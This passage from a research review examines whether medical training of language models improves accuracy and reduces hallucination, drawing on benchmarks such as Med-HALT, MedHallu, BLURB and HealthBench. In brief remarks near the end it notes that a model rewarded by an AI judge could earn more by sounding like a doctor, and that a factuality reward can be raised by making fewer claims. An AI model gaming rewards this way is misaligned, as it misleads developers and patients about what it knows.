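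### Which findings apply to knowledge in the weights

Most of this evidence concerns graphs that a system consults when it receives a question. Zeng and colleagues sorted 21 of the systems by how they use UMLS. Five put it in the prompt as text, nine use a separate component to read it as a graph, and seven use it only during training, so they answer questions with only what the model's weights retain. The retraining experiment covers systems with a separate graph component, and the tests with newer models cover systems that put UMLS in the prompt.

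A model with UMLS in its weights, such as Klila and colleagues' BERTUMLS, doesn't have to match a question to the graph before answering, so it can't lose the answer options in linking or pruning, and no program can replace SOD1 with alcohol. The results for QA-GNN therefore don't show that training on triples is useless. DRAGON is a mixed case because it was trained on text and graph together but also uses the graph when answering questions. It found no concept in 24.5% of the answer options.

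The problems with releases and filters do apply to graph-trained weights. If developers don't name the release they used, no one else can repeat the training. The stored facts also go out of date, as with ranitidine. Vladika and colleagues trained their adapters on the first UMLS release of 2023, and NLM has since published at least six more.

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that the graph itself raises the score. The study tested encoders that receive graph facts alongside each text, replacing the matching facts with random ones in both fine-tuning and testing. KeBioLM, a biomedical encoder, had to find the names of diseases, chemicals and genes in five datasets. Matching facts never beat random ones by more than 0.7 points of F1, and random facts did better on two of the datasets. K-BERT, which inserts triples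 into sentences, scored 94.0 on medical names with matching facts from a medical graph, 93.9 with random facts and 93.8 with random numbers. Plain BERT scored 92.5, so random numbers produced most of the gain that a comparison of only K-BERT and BERT would credit to the medical facts.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treat added facts as noise, which can make training slightly more robust. But when they replaced a huge general graph with simple category labels, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal, matching facts beat random ones by 3.9 points on one test of recognising relations. This supports Zeng and colleagues' view that the choice and preparation of facts matter, though the test was not medical.

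Fu and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning stage, and they acknowledge that adding knowledge during pretraining has had some success. Their finding therefore applies most directly to methods that attach facts to each example, and less to BERTUMLS or the adapters, which learned from the triples themselves. Researchers could run a similar control for those models by training one copy of BERT on the UMLS text and another on the same text with the tails of the triples shuffled, so that metformin might be listed as treating a broken wrist. Both copies would train on the same medical vocabulary, but only the first would train on the true relations. If they scored the same on medical questions, BERT's gain from UMLS would have come from the vocabulary.

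## Does medical training reduce false statements?

Even a model that has learned true relations between drugs and diseases won't necessarily make fewer false statements. That also depends on what it does when it doesn't know an answer, because it can either decline or guess. Suppose a hospital puts the same 100 questions to an invented model before and after medical training:

| Outcome | Before | After |
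|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Declined | 30 | 5 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but the number of false answers rises from 20 to 35. The model may not have learned any medicine. It now answers 25 questions it used to decline, and guessing ten of them right would account for the whole gain in accuracy.

Whether the trained model is better depends on how heavily false answers are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the score is 50 − 20*c* before training and 60 − 35*c* after it, so training helps only if *c* is below about 0.67. A wrong answer about a drug dose probably deserves a much larger penalty. Most multiple-choice exams don't penalize wrong answers or give credit for declining, so they would show only the increase in right answers.

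### Why new facts can make a model less accurate

Fine-tuning might cause this change if the training data include facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a training example asks which gene causes a rare disease, and the model has never seen the answer. Training rewards it for giving the right name and never for saying it doesn't know. After thousands of such examples, the model may have learned to give a plausible name whether or not it knows the answer.

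The controlled experiment behind this idea comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights alone. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model always got it right and as unknown if it never did, with two grades in between. Then they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

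The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get more of the test questions wrong, and the damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Gekhman and colleagues described this with a linear formula:

accuracy = β₀ + β(known) × N(known)/N + β(unknown) × N(unknown)/N

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and N(known) and N(unknown) are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. The coefficient β(known) was positive and β(unknown) was negative. Stopping training early, before the model had learned the unknown facts, avoided most of the harm, and so did removing those facts from the training set. But either method means giving up on teaching the model new facts, which is the main reason for medical training.

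Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and found a way to avoid it without giving up the new facts. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia, then tested it on other facts it had known reliably before. Its accuracy on these reached 93% while it was still learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. The study defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to answer correctly, so the experiment measures factual accuracy lost through forgetting.

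Kaplan and colleagues then trained only the feed-forward weights, which gave almost the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention weights, the model learned the format and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old facts, but it learned just 1% of the new ones.

Their other remedy, self-distillation, allows new facts. They fine-tune the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then continue on all the facts with the loss

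L = L(task) + λ × L(distill)

L(task) is the usual next-word loss. L(distill) grows as the model's probabilities for each token move away from those of the saved copy, and λ, set to 1, controls how much L(distill) counts. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points from its peak. Methods that keep the weights close to their earlier values left accuracy on the old facts at 78–84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

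Self-distillation also helped on more realistic data. Training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions with answers, left accuracy on held-out facts 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation.

### A habit of guessing, or interference between similar names?

Kaplan and colleagues also questioned the explanation that the model learns to guess. They trained it on statements that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. If the damage comes from learning to guess, both kinds of name should do equal harm, because the model has no information about either.

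Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while facts about the codes never lowered it by more than 4. The researchers also made names with four degrees of resemblance to real ones. With 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy fell more as the resemblance increased, by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. They conclude that a new fact disturbs old facts stored under similar names. For example, after the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it is more likely to put Milan there too.

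This experiment doesn't rule out an increase in guessing, though, because it counts only questions that the model used to answer correctly. A model could keep all its old knowledge and still start inventing answers to questions it would once have declined to answer.

A habit of guessing should come mainly from fine-tuning on questions, such as the 24,000 that Dedhia and colleagues generated from UMLS paths, because each of them has an answer and none of the answers is "I don't know". Interference could come from any training that adds facts, including continued pretraining on papers and triples rewritten as sentences. Medical facts may be especially prone to interference because many medical names share parts, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test medical names. For example, cefazolin, cefoxitin and ceftazidime are antibiotics with different uses, and a new fact about one might damage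 what the model knows about the others.

Other researchers have found that new facts cause hallucinations in more varied settings. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the effect with several types of fact, using a set of biographies they built to control what was new to the model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning only on what a model already knows, cites controlled experiments that found it in short questions, long written answers and ordinary instruction data. These findings make the risk to medical models credible, but measuring it requires comparing medical models with general ones.

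### Eleven models on Med-HALT

Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on Med-HALT. In the revised version of their paper, from November 2025, the median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones (p = 0.012). MedGemma's scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

The p-value comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the models' ranks. Seven general and four medical models make 28 pairs, and the general model did better in 27 of them. Labelling four of the eleven models "medical" at random would produce a split at least this uneven in 4 of the 330 possible choices, or 1.2%.

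The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups differ in more than medical training. The table lists the models in the paper's first version, from early 2025, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma from the revised version, which dropped some of the general models.

| Model | Type | Released | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 2024 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4o mini | General | 2024 | Undisclosed |
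| o1-preview | General | 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | General | 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General | 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | General | 2025 | Undisclosed |
| o3-mini | General | 2025 | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 2025 | 671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 2025 | Undisclosed |
| PMC-LLaMA | Medical | 2023 | 7 or 13 |
| MedAlpaca | Medical | 2023 | 13 |
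| AlpaCare | Medical | 2023 | 13 |
| MedGemma | Medical | 2025 | 4 or 27 |

Three of the four medical models are based on Meta's early LLaMA models and came out in 2023, before every general model in the table. They are probably also much smaller. The fourth, MedGemma, is recent, but even its best score was below the median for the general models. Its base model, Gemma 3, might have scored just as low. The comparison shows that a hospital in 2025 would have done better with a leading general model than with one of these medical models. It can't show whether medical training made any of them hallucinate more, because Kim and colleagues compare the two groups rather than each medical model with its base.

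Med-HALT also measures some things that matter little to patients. Three of its seven tests check reasoning by asking the model to judge whether a suggested answer is right, recognize that none of the options is correct, or identify a nonsensical question. The other four test whether it can match a PubMed paper's title or abstract to its web address or identification number. An invented web address is a hallucination, but a model that can't recall the real one may still state the paper's findings correctly. The scoring in the paper's first version gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 0.25 for any other, so "I don't know" lost as many points as an invented answer.

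The physicians' annotations in the same paper don't fill the gap, because they cover only 20 cases and five models, all of them general.

The two medians don't establish that narrow medical fine-tuning can make models confabulate through overfitting, though *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) cites them as a sign of this. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, and Med-HALT contains no images. The review's abstract also credits step-by-step reasoning with "up to 86.4% hallucination reduction", but the body explains that 86.4% is the share of comparisons in which such reasoning reduced hallucinations at all.

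### Spotting other models' false answers

In MedHallu, a model judges whether an answer is a hallucination. The models tested include one medical model and the general model it was built from. Pandit and colleagues tested each model with and without the passage that contained the relevant facts. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | Without passage | With passage |
|---|---|---|
| Nine general models, average | 0.554 | 0.789 |
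| Four medical models, average | 0.522 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| UltraMedical, built from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.619 | 0.773 |
| Med42 8B | 0.416 | 0.797 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.570 | 0.648 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.484 | 0.424 |

The averages for the general models come from the individual scores in the paper and leave out GPT-4o, the best model, which scored 0.737 without the passage and 0.877 with it. The paper gives slightly lower averages of 0.533 and 0.784.

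The medical and general models performed similarly without the passage, but the general models did clearly better with it. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the medical models gained less because they already had the knowledge, but then they should have outperformed the general models without the passage, and on average they did not. OpenBioLLM even got worse when given the passage, although the paper reports that every model benefited. A likelier explanation is that medical training made some models worse at using a long prompt, which would fit Jeong and colleagues' finding that it made some models worse at answering in the required format.

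UltraMedical is the best evidence here for medical training. Without the passage, its F1 score was almost 0.1 higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. The F1 and precision scores imply that Llama caught about 39% of the hallucinated answers and UltraMedical about 59%. However, UltraMedical's precision, the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, was 0.66, compared with 0.79 for Llama. It flagged more answers overall, including more true ones. With the passage, UltraMedical's advantage disappeared.

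F1 is also a poor guide on this test. If half of the answers are hallucinated, a program that labels every answer a hallucination scores 0.667, and only GPT-4o beat that without the passage. The way Pandit and colleagues chose the false answers may also have lowered some general models' scores. They normally kept an answer only if it fooled at least one of GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then tested the same three models on those answers.

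MedHallu is no longer hard for newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a database entry with results for 13 models, marks the test as saturated.

### Letting models answer "not sure"

Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". The next table shows precision with and without that option, and the share of answers the models still judged when they had it.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Share judged |
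|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 79.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.5% | 82.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| UltraMedical | 56.4% | 49.1% | 69.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | 51.3% | 50.5% | 99.2% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 56.3% | 48.4% | 99.7% |

In this part of the study, precision rose for eight of the ten general models and fell for all three medical models. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM almost never declined, but the same was true of Llama 3.1 8B, so medical training may not be the reason. UltraMedical declined 30% of the time, and the judgments it did make were less precise than before. Declining helps only if a model can identify its doubtful answers, which UltraMedical apparently could not do.

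These scores are noisy. UltraMedical's precision was 65.7% in the main test and 56.4% here, even though it had no passage and was required to answer in both tests. The strongest models' gains also had a drawback, since GPT-4o declined to judge two thirds of the answers.

### False premises about medical images

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) introduced a 1,000-question test for models that read images. The questions cover CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, ECGs and tissue slides. A quarter are ordinary questions. The rest don't match the image, assume something false, or openly suggest a false clinical claim. The table shows percent accuracy for seven of the ten models.

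| Model | Ordinary | Wrong image | False premise | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
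| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 72.9 |

Cao and Peng compare MedGemma 4B with Qwen3-VL 4B, and LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5, and find that the general model in each pair does better on every type of image. They call medical fine-tuning "an illusion of progress". But Qwen3-VL is a newer model from a different company, and MedGemma's base model, Gemma 3, is not among the ten models they test. LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-1.5 are more closely related, but LLaVA-Med came out first, so its developers can't have built it from LLaVA-1.5.

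Scores can change greatly from one model generation to the next without any medical training. On questions with a false premise, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 20.0% and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 92.0%. This 72-point difference is almost exactly the gap between MedGemma 4B and Qwen3-VL 4B, so a newer general model could beat MedGemma by this much even if medical training did no harm.

The two MedGemma models answered ordinary questions equally well, but the larger one rejected far more false premises. Interpreting an image and detecting a false premise in a question therefore seem to be partly separate skills. LLaVA-Med scored 0% on 250 questions, which suggests that it either accepted every false premise or could not answer in the required form.

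*MedVH*, an earlier test based on chest X-rays, found that medical image models did better than general ones on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more, as in the invented example at the start of this section. The medical models had been fine-tuned on small datasets, which may have taught them to answer medical questions without teaching them to recognize when a question has no valid answer.

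In *MedHallTune* (2025), the newer medical image models Chiron-o1, Lingshu and Hulu-Med consistently beat general models such as Qwen2.5-VL on questions that misdescribe something in an image. Lingshu is built on Qwen2.5-VL, so its lead over that model is evidence that medical training can reduce hallucination.

### Training aimed at false statements

Most medical training rewards a model for matching text or choosing the right option, but developers can instead reward it for making fewer false statements. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 7B write several answers to each question and estimated the share of true claims in each, using either a reference text or the model's own confidence. They then trained the model to prefer the answers with the higher share. On medical questions, its factual error rate was 40% lower than that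 of Llama 2 7B Chat, the ordinary chat model made from the same base.

This is stronger evidence about false statements than any exam score, because it concerns claims in written answers and the two models share a base. But it doesn't support biomedical pretraining, because the method adds no medical text. The metric, like the reward in Lung-R1, is the share of claims that are true, so a model can score higher by making fewer claims. A shorter answer with no errors may be what a patient needs, or it may leave out a warning.

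*MedHallTune* also includes training on examples of hallucinations about medical images. On questions that misdescribe something in an image, the fine-tuned model scored 5.73 for clinical accuracy, compared with an average of 5.08 for models without this training. It scored 6.98 for risk, where higher means safer, compared with an average of 6.15. These gains are modest, and the fine-tuned model had been trained on the same kind of question. Lamarche and colleagues improved Llama 3 8B's ability to detect hallucinations by training it on MedHal's tasks, but a model that is better at detecting hallucinations may still produce them.

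Developers could also train a model to decline to answer. According to Dang and colleagues, earlier work found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training. If those answers were "I don't know", the model should learn to say so. Pandit and colleagues offered "not sure" only as an option in the prompt, so their results don't show how such training would affect a medical model.

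Most training on knowledge graphs instead encourages models to guess. Kansal and Jha's reward gives 0.1 for a right answer and takes away 1 point for a wrong one. A model that declines has not given the right answer, so it presumably loses the point as well, and guessing is always the better choice despite the large penalty. A reward of, say, −0.2 for declining would change this. A model with a 90% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = −0.01 for answering and should answer, while one with a 50% chance would have an expected reward of −0.45 and should decline.

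The most direct evidence that biomedical pretraining reduces false statements in written answers still comes from Doll and colleagues' German models, which GPT-4.1 judged to hallucinate less than their base models. The nearest equivalent for knowledge-graph training is that doctors preferred MedReason's explanations, which GPT-4o wrote.

### The same question in other words

Medical training could also affect self-consistency. The news article *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* describes how the radiologist Judy Gichoya questioned MedGemma about X-rays. The model found the problem in one image when she asked a detailed question, but described "a normal adult chest" when she just asked what it saw. In another, it correctly identified gas under the diaphragm, which can be a sign of a perforated bowel, but gave several false diagnoses when she changed the wording slightly.

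These are two examples from one model, and general models also change their answers when the wording changes. To find out whether medical training makes this better or worse, researchers would need to ask a medical model and its base model several versions of each question and compare how consistently each one answers. Jeong and colleagues had much of the data for this, because they ran up to 110 prompts on each model, but they used the results only to choose the most accurate prompt.

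## Do gains on exam questions carry over to other medical tasks?

Doctors and patients are more likely to want a model to find a drug name in a record, summarise a note or write an answer to a question than to choose among four options. Researchers have tested medical models on these tasks less often than on exams. As with exams, the results are most informative when the medical model is compared with the general model it was built from, or at least one with the same design.

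### The encoders of 2020

The broadest gains came from encoders. In tests by Gu and colleagues, PubMedBERT beat BERT on all 13 BLURB datasets. The two models have the same design and size, but PubMedBERT was pretrained only on PubMed text. The table averages both models' scores within each type of task.

| Type of task | Test items | BERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking names of diseases, drugs and genes | 25,756 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
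| Picking out the parts of a clinical trial | 16,364 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Finding relations, such as drug interactions | 21,995 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 20 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Sorting cancer abstracts by topic | 371 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Answering questions | 640 | 61.0 | 71.7 |

The overall BLURB score rose by five points, and two thirds of that rise came from sentence similarity and question answering, which together have only 660 test items. The survey *Pre-trained Language Models in Biomedical Domain* (2021) reports that biomedical encoders did especially well on these two tasks, where the best beat BERT and RoBERTa by more than 10%. But the gain on BioASQ's yes-or-no questions amounts to 24 answers, and PubMedBERT scored about the same on PubMedQA as a model that always answered "yes" would. The smaller gains on names and relations are better evidence because they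 were measured on thousands of items.

Part of the gain on names probably comes from PubMedBERT's vocabulary. Gu and colleagues give the example of a gene called "epithelial-restricted with serine box". BioBERT breaks the name into fragments and makes a mistake that PubMedBERT avoids.

*The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) trained encoders on 4, 8 and 12 gigabytes of biomedical text, while PubMedBERT was trained on 21. On disease names, BERT scored 84.3 and the new encoders scored 87.7, 87.9 and 88.0, so the first 4 gigabytes produced nearly all of the improvement. On PubMedQA, none of the three scored above 55.2%.

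The type of medical text mattered more. ClinicalBERT is BioBERT with further pretraining on hospital notes, which made it worse at reading research papers. Its BLURB score fell from BioBERT's 80.3 to 77.3, and its accuracy on BioASQ fell from 84.1% to 68.5%.

### Reading hospital notes

Conversely, training on clinical notes helps models with tasks that use such notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on MedNLI, RadQA and CLIP. In RadQA, the model answers a doctor's question by marking a passage in a radiology report. In CLIP, it finds the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a blood test.

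The team trained two sizes of Google's T5, a model that reads text and then writes an answer, from scratch on notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. They fine-tuned every model on each task and compared the new models with the ordinary T5 models, which had learned mainly from web text. The table gives accuracy for MedNLI and F1 for the other two tasks. The last column shows results for a larger general model.

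| Task | T5, 0.22B → clinical version | T5, 0.77B → clinical version | T5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 81.8 → 85.5 | 84.9 → 87.2 | 86.9 |
| RadQA | 66.2 → 71.0 | 70.0 → 74.5 | 72.9 |
| CLIP | 59.4 → 65.2 | 62.9 → 66.3 | 64.0 |

The clinical version scored higher in every comparison at equal size, and the larger one slightly outscored a general model with four times as many weights. When the team instead continued pretraining the small T5 on the same notes, the gains on RadQA and CLIP were smaller, perhaps because of an unsuitable learning rate. Among the models they tested, clinical pretraining helped most when only 5% or 10% of the labelled examples were available for fine-tuning, which matters to hospitals because labelling notes takes doctors' time.

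These gains may be smaller at other hospitals, because the clinical T5 models were trained on text from MIMIC, which is also the source of the notes in all three tests.

Two other models in the study show that a model can score higher on exam questions and still do worse on other medical tasks. PubMedGPT has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on PubMed, while GatorTron has 345 million and was trained mostly on hospital notes. PubMedGPT scored about 10 points higher on the US licensing exam, but GatorTron did better on MedNLI (88.3% to 87.0%) and RadQA (75.9 to 69.8). On CLIP, each model scored higher on one of the two versions of F1. The models differ in design as well as training text, so the comparison isn't strict, but it fits Jeong and colleagues' finding that models trained mainly on papers tied with their base models on clinical notes after fine-tuning.

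Whether a hospital should pay for a clinical model depends on how much text it has to process. Someone else has already pretrained the general model, but a larger model uses more computing on each note. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as processing one. The team estimates that the 0.77B clinical T5 would have to process about 40 billion tokens before the computing it saved over the 3B T5 made up for its pretraining. The University of Florida's health system produces about 15 billion tokens a year, so running a single task once on every note would take more than two and a half years to reach that point. Running several tasks would shorten that time. The estimate dates from 2023, and general models the size of the 3B T5 have improved a great deal since.

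### Eight models, 18 checkpoints each

None of these tasks requires a model to write a long answer. The most detailed study of free-text answers is *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (November 2026), by most of the team behind the German DeFineMed models. They took eight instruction-tuned Qwen models (four Qwen2.5 and four Qwen3) with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and trained each once on FineMed-de, a German medical corpus of 9.5 billion tokens. They saved 18 checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and merged each with the original model by SLERP, as they had for DeFineMed.

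They then tested every merged checkpoint on the German multiple-choice questions they had used before. They also had each checkpoint and the original model answer 216 medical prompts in free text, and GPT-5-mini picked the better answer or declared a tie. A statistical model turned these judgements into a preference score, where 0.5 means that GPT-5-mini favoured neither model.

The judge's preferences rose quickly and levelled off after 2 to 3 billion tokens, at 0.61–0.70 for the Qwen2.5 models and 0.53–0.64 for Qwen3. Accuracy rose more gradually. To compare the two, the team fitted a saturating curve to each series of checkpoints:

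y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀) × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here *x* is the number of training tokens in billions, y₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches, and τ sets how fast it gets there. The gain is 90% complete when e^(−x/τ) has shrunk to 0.1, which happens at

x = τ × ln 10 ≈ 2.3τ

Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, its ceiling is 66% and τ is 1.5 billion tokens. After 1.5 billion tokens it has made 63% of its possible gain and scores 63.8%. After about 3.5 billion it has made 90% and scores 65.4%. The remaining 6 billion tokens in the corpus can add about 0.6 points.

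The median model made 90% of its gain in the judge's preferences after 1.7 billion tokens, and 90% of its gain in accuracy after 3.5 billion. A model on that accuracy curve has already made 67% of its gain by 1.7 billion tokens. The models were therefore learning facts from the start, but about a third of the gain in accuracy came after the judge's preferences had nearly stopped rising.

The evidence for the gap is suggestive. The team discarded two of the eight accuracy curves because they were too flat or noisy to fit. Of the six remaining models, all but Qwen2.5 1.5B reached the mark earlier for preferences than for accuracy. If either order were equally likely, at least five of six models would show this pattern 11% of the time. A test that also uses the sizes of the differences gives p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The individual estimates are also rough. For Qwen3 0.6B,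 accuracy reached the mark after an estimated 6.3 billion tokens, with a confidence interval from 3.8 to 13.7 billion, well past the end of the training run.

The 90% mark shows when a gain is nearly complete but not how large it is. A model that improved by one point and then stopped would reach the mark sooner than one that kept improving for the whole run.

### Sounding medical before knowing more

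A model can pick up the style of medical writing faster than its content. Next-word training rewards the model for learning both, but every page of a medical corpus contains the usual terms and phrasing, while any one fact may appear on only a few pages.

The team checked this without a judge by counting how often each token appeared in a model's answers before and after training, then measuring how much the two distributions differed. This shift was 90% complete after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, close to the figure for preferences. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" would change this measure, but it can't be used to tell whether the sentence containing those words is true.

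GPT-5-mini also scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, engagement, depth and factuality. In the Qwen2.5 family, the first three rose early and then levelled off, while factuality kept rising to the end of training, most clearly in the 3B and 7B models. Factuality scores closely followed each model's exam accuracy, which is some evidence that they reflect factual correctness. But a single judge gave all five scores, and it can't catch errors it doesn't recognize. The Qwen3 models changed much less on every aspect, and Qwen3 8B hardly improved in factuality.

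Results on HealthBench were less encouraging. The team used 180 of its conversations, 29 originally in German and 151 machine-translated. Only two of the eight models ended with higher scores than they started with. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and Qwen3 0.6B rose from about 0.01 to no more than 0.05. The three larger Qwen3 models all ended below their starting scores, including the 8B model, which had started at about 0.30.

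The two models that improved also had the clearest gains in exam accuracy. The team concludes that criteria written by physicians reward factual content more than style. This is plausible, but HealthBench also rewards careful behaviour, such as pointing out uncertainty, and training on web pages may weaken such habits. The team did not give the models instruction training afterwards, which might have restored them. With only 180 conversations, some of these small changes may also be noise.

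No doctor rated any of the answers. The team chose GPT-5-mini as the judge because it agreed well with GPT-5.4 on 100 pairs of answers, which shows that the two OpenAI models rate answers similarly. A developer who relied on such a judge might stop training while the model was still learning facts, or mistake a fluent model for a knowledgeable one. The risk is greater if the judge's ratings are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, because a model could then get higher rewards by sounding like a doctor.

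### Summaries and long records

Tasks such as summarising a note test faithfulness to the text rather than recall. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) compared medical models with general ones on such tasks and on case challenges from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*). They chose material that was unlikely to be in the medical models' training data.

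The table shows four medical models, each with the general model that Dorfner and colleagues treat as its base. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last two give ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score that takes word order into account.

| Task | Llama 3 8B → OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 70B → OpenBioLLM 70B | Mistral 7B → BioMistral | Mistral 7B → JSL-MedMNX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* cases | 57.1 → 17.9 | 65.0 → 66.4 | 52.1 → 27.9 | 52.1 → 53.6 |
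| *NEJM* cases | 64.3 → 30.0 | 74.6 → 74.1 | 46.4 → 37.2 | 46.4 → 46.7 |
| MedNLI | 74.1 → 44.9 | 79.4 → 80.9 | 69.9 → 62.8 | 69.9 → 79.3 |
| Listing a patient's problems from a note | 22.7 → 10.8 | 25.4 → 12.1 | 19.6 → 16.9 | 19.6 → 19.5 |
| Shortening a patient's question | 32.2 → 26.2 | 36.6 → 30.7 | 33.5 → 25.9 | 33.5 → 32.5 |

OpenBioLLM 70B is the most informative case. It matched Llama 3 70B on the cases and on MedNLI, where the answer is a choice among options, but its score for listing a patient's problems fell by half. The drop isn't only a matter of wording, because Dorfner and colleagues also scored the list on the UMLS concepts it shared with the reference, and that score fell from 29.1 to 17.7.

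On LongHealth, a set of questions about 20 long fictional patient records, OpenBioLLM 70B was much worse than Llama 3 70B at recognising when a record didn't contain the answer (62.9% against 91.7%). It was nearly as good at answering questions about a record (80.2% against 81.7%) and at doing so when unrelated documents surrounded the record (75.6% against 77.9%). A model that fails to recognise missing information might give a doctor a blood pressure that nobody measured. JSL-MedMNX, by contrast, did better than Mistral on the missing answers and worse on the other questions.

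Several features of the study may make the medical models look worse than they are. Dorfner and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, as Jeong and colleagues did. They also compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral, though its developers had started from version 0.1. Another medical model, PMC-LLaMA, got 2.3% of the *NEJM* cases right, far below chance, so some of these scores must reflect unusable answers. The smaller medical models' lower scores are therefore hard to interpret. OpenBioLLM 70B's results are more convincing because the model clearly could answer in the required format on other tasks.

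Overlap scores such as ROUGE are also poor measures of faithfulness. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports expert ratings of entries to the 2023 and 2024 rounds of a contest in rewriting biomedical abstracts for the public. The organisers' own system, a prompted large language model, scored 46.8 on ROUGE-L, and experts rated its accuracy at 94.9 out of 100. A competing team's system scored higher on ROUGE-L, at 56.5, but experts rated its accuracy at only 75.0.

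In a later round of ratings, the organisers' system scored 97.7 for accuracy and human rewritings averaged 96.2, but the system's text was harder to read. The experts judged accuracy on only three sentences from each of 40 abstracts, so the difference is tiny. They checked whether each rewriting matched its abstract, so one that repeated a wrong finding would still score well. The organisers also found occasional large and convincing hallucinations. The ratings compare whole systems, so they can't show whether medical training would have helped any of them.

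### Judging reports of clinical trials

Many medical models trained almost entirely on papers, so they might be expected to do well at appraising them. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) tested this with CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should include. The test used 139 abstracts that experts had already checked, 99 on preventing depression in young people and 40 on COVID-19. For each checklist item, the model reads the abstract and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the abstract gives the number of participants in each group.

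BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM all did worse than their general counterparts, Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Laï-king and Paroubek suggest that the task needs little medical knowledge, since the answer to most questions is either in the abstract or clearly missing from it. They still find the result surprising, because these models were trained heavily on biomedical papers.

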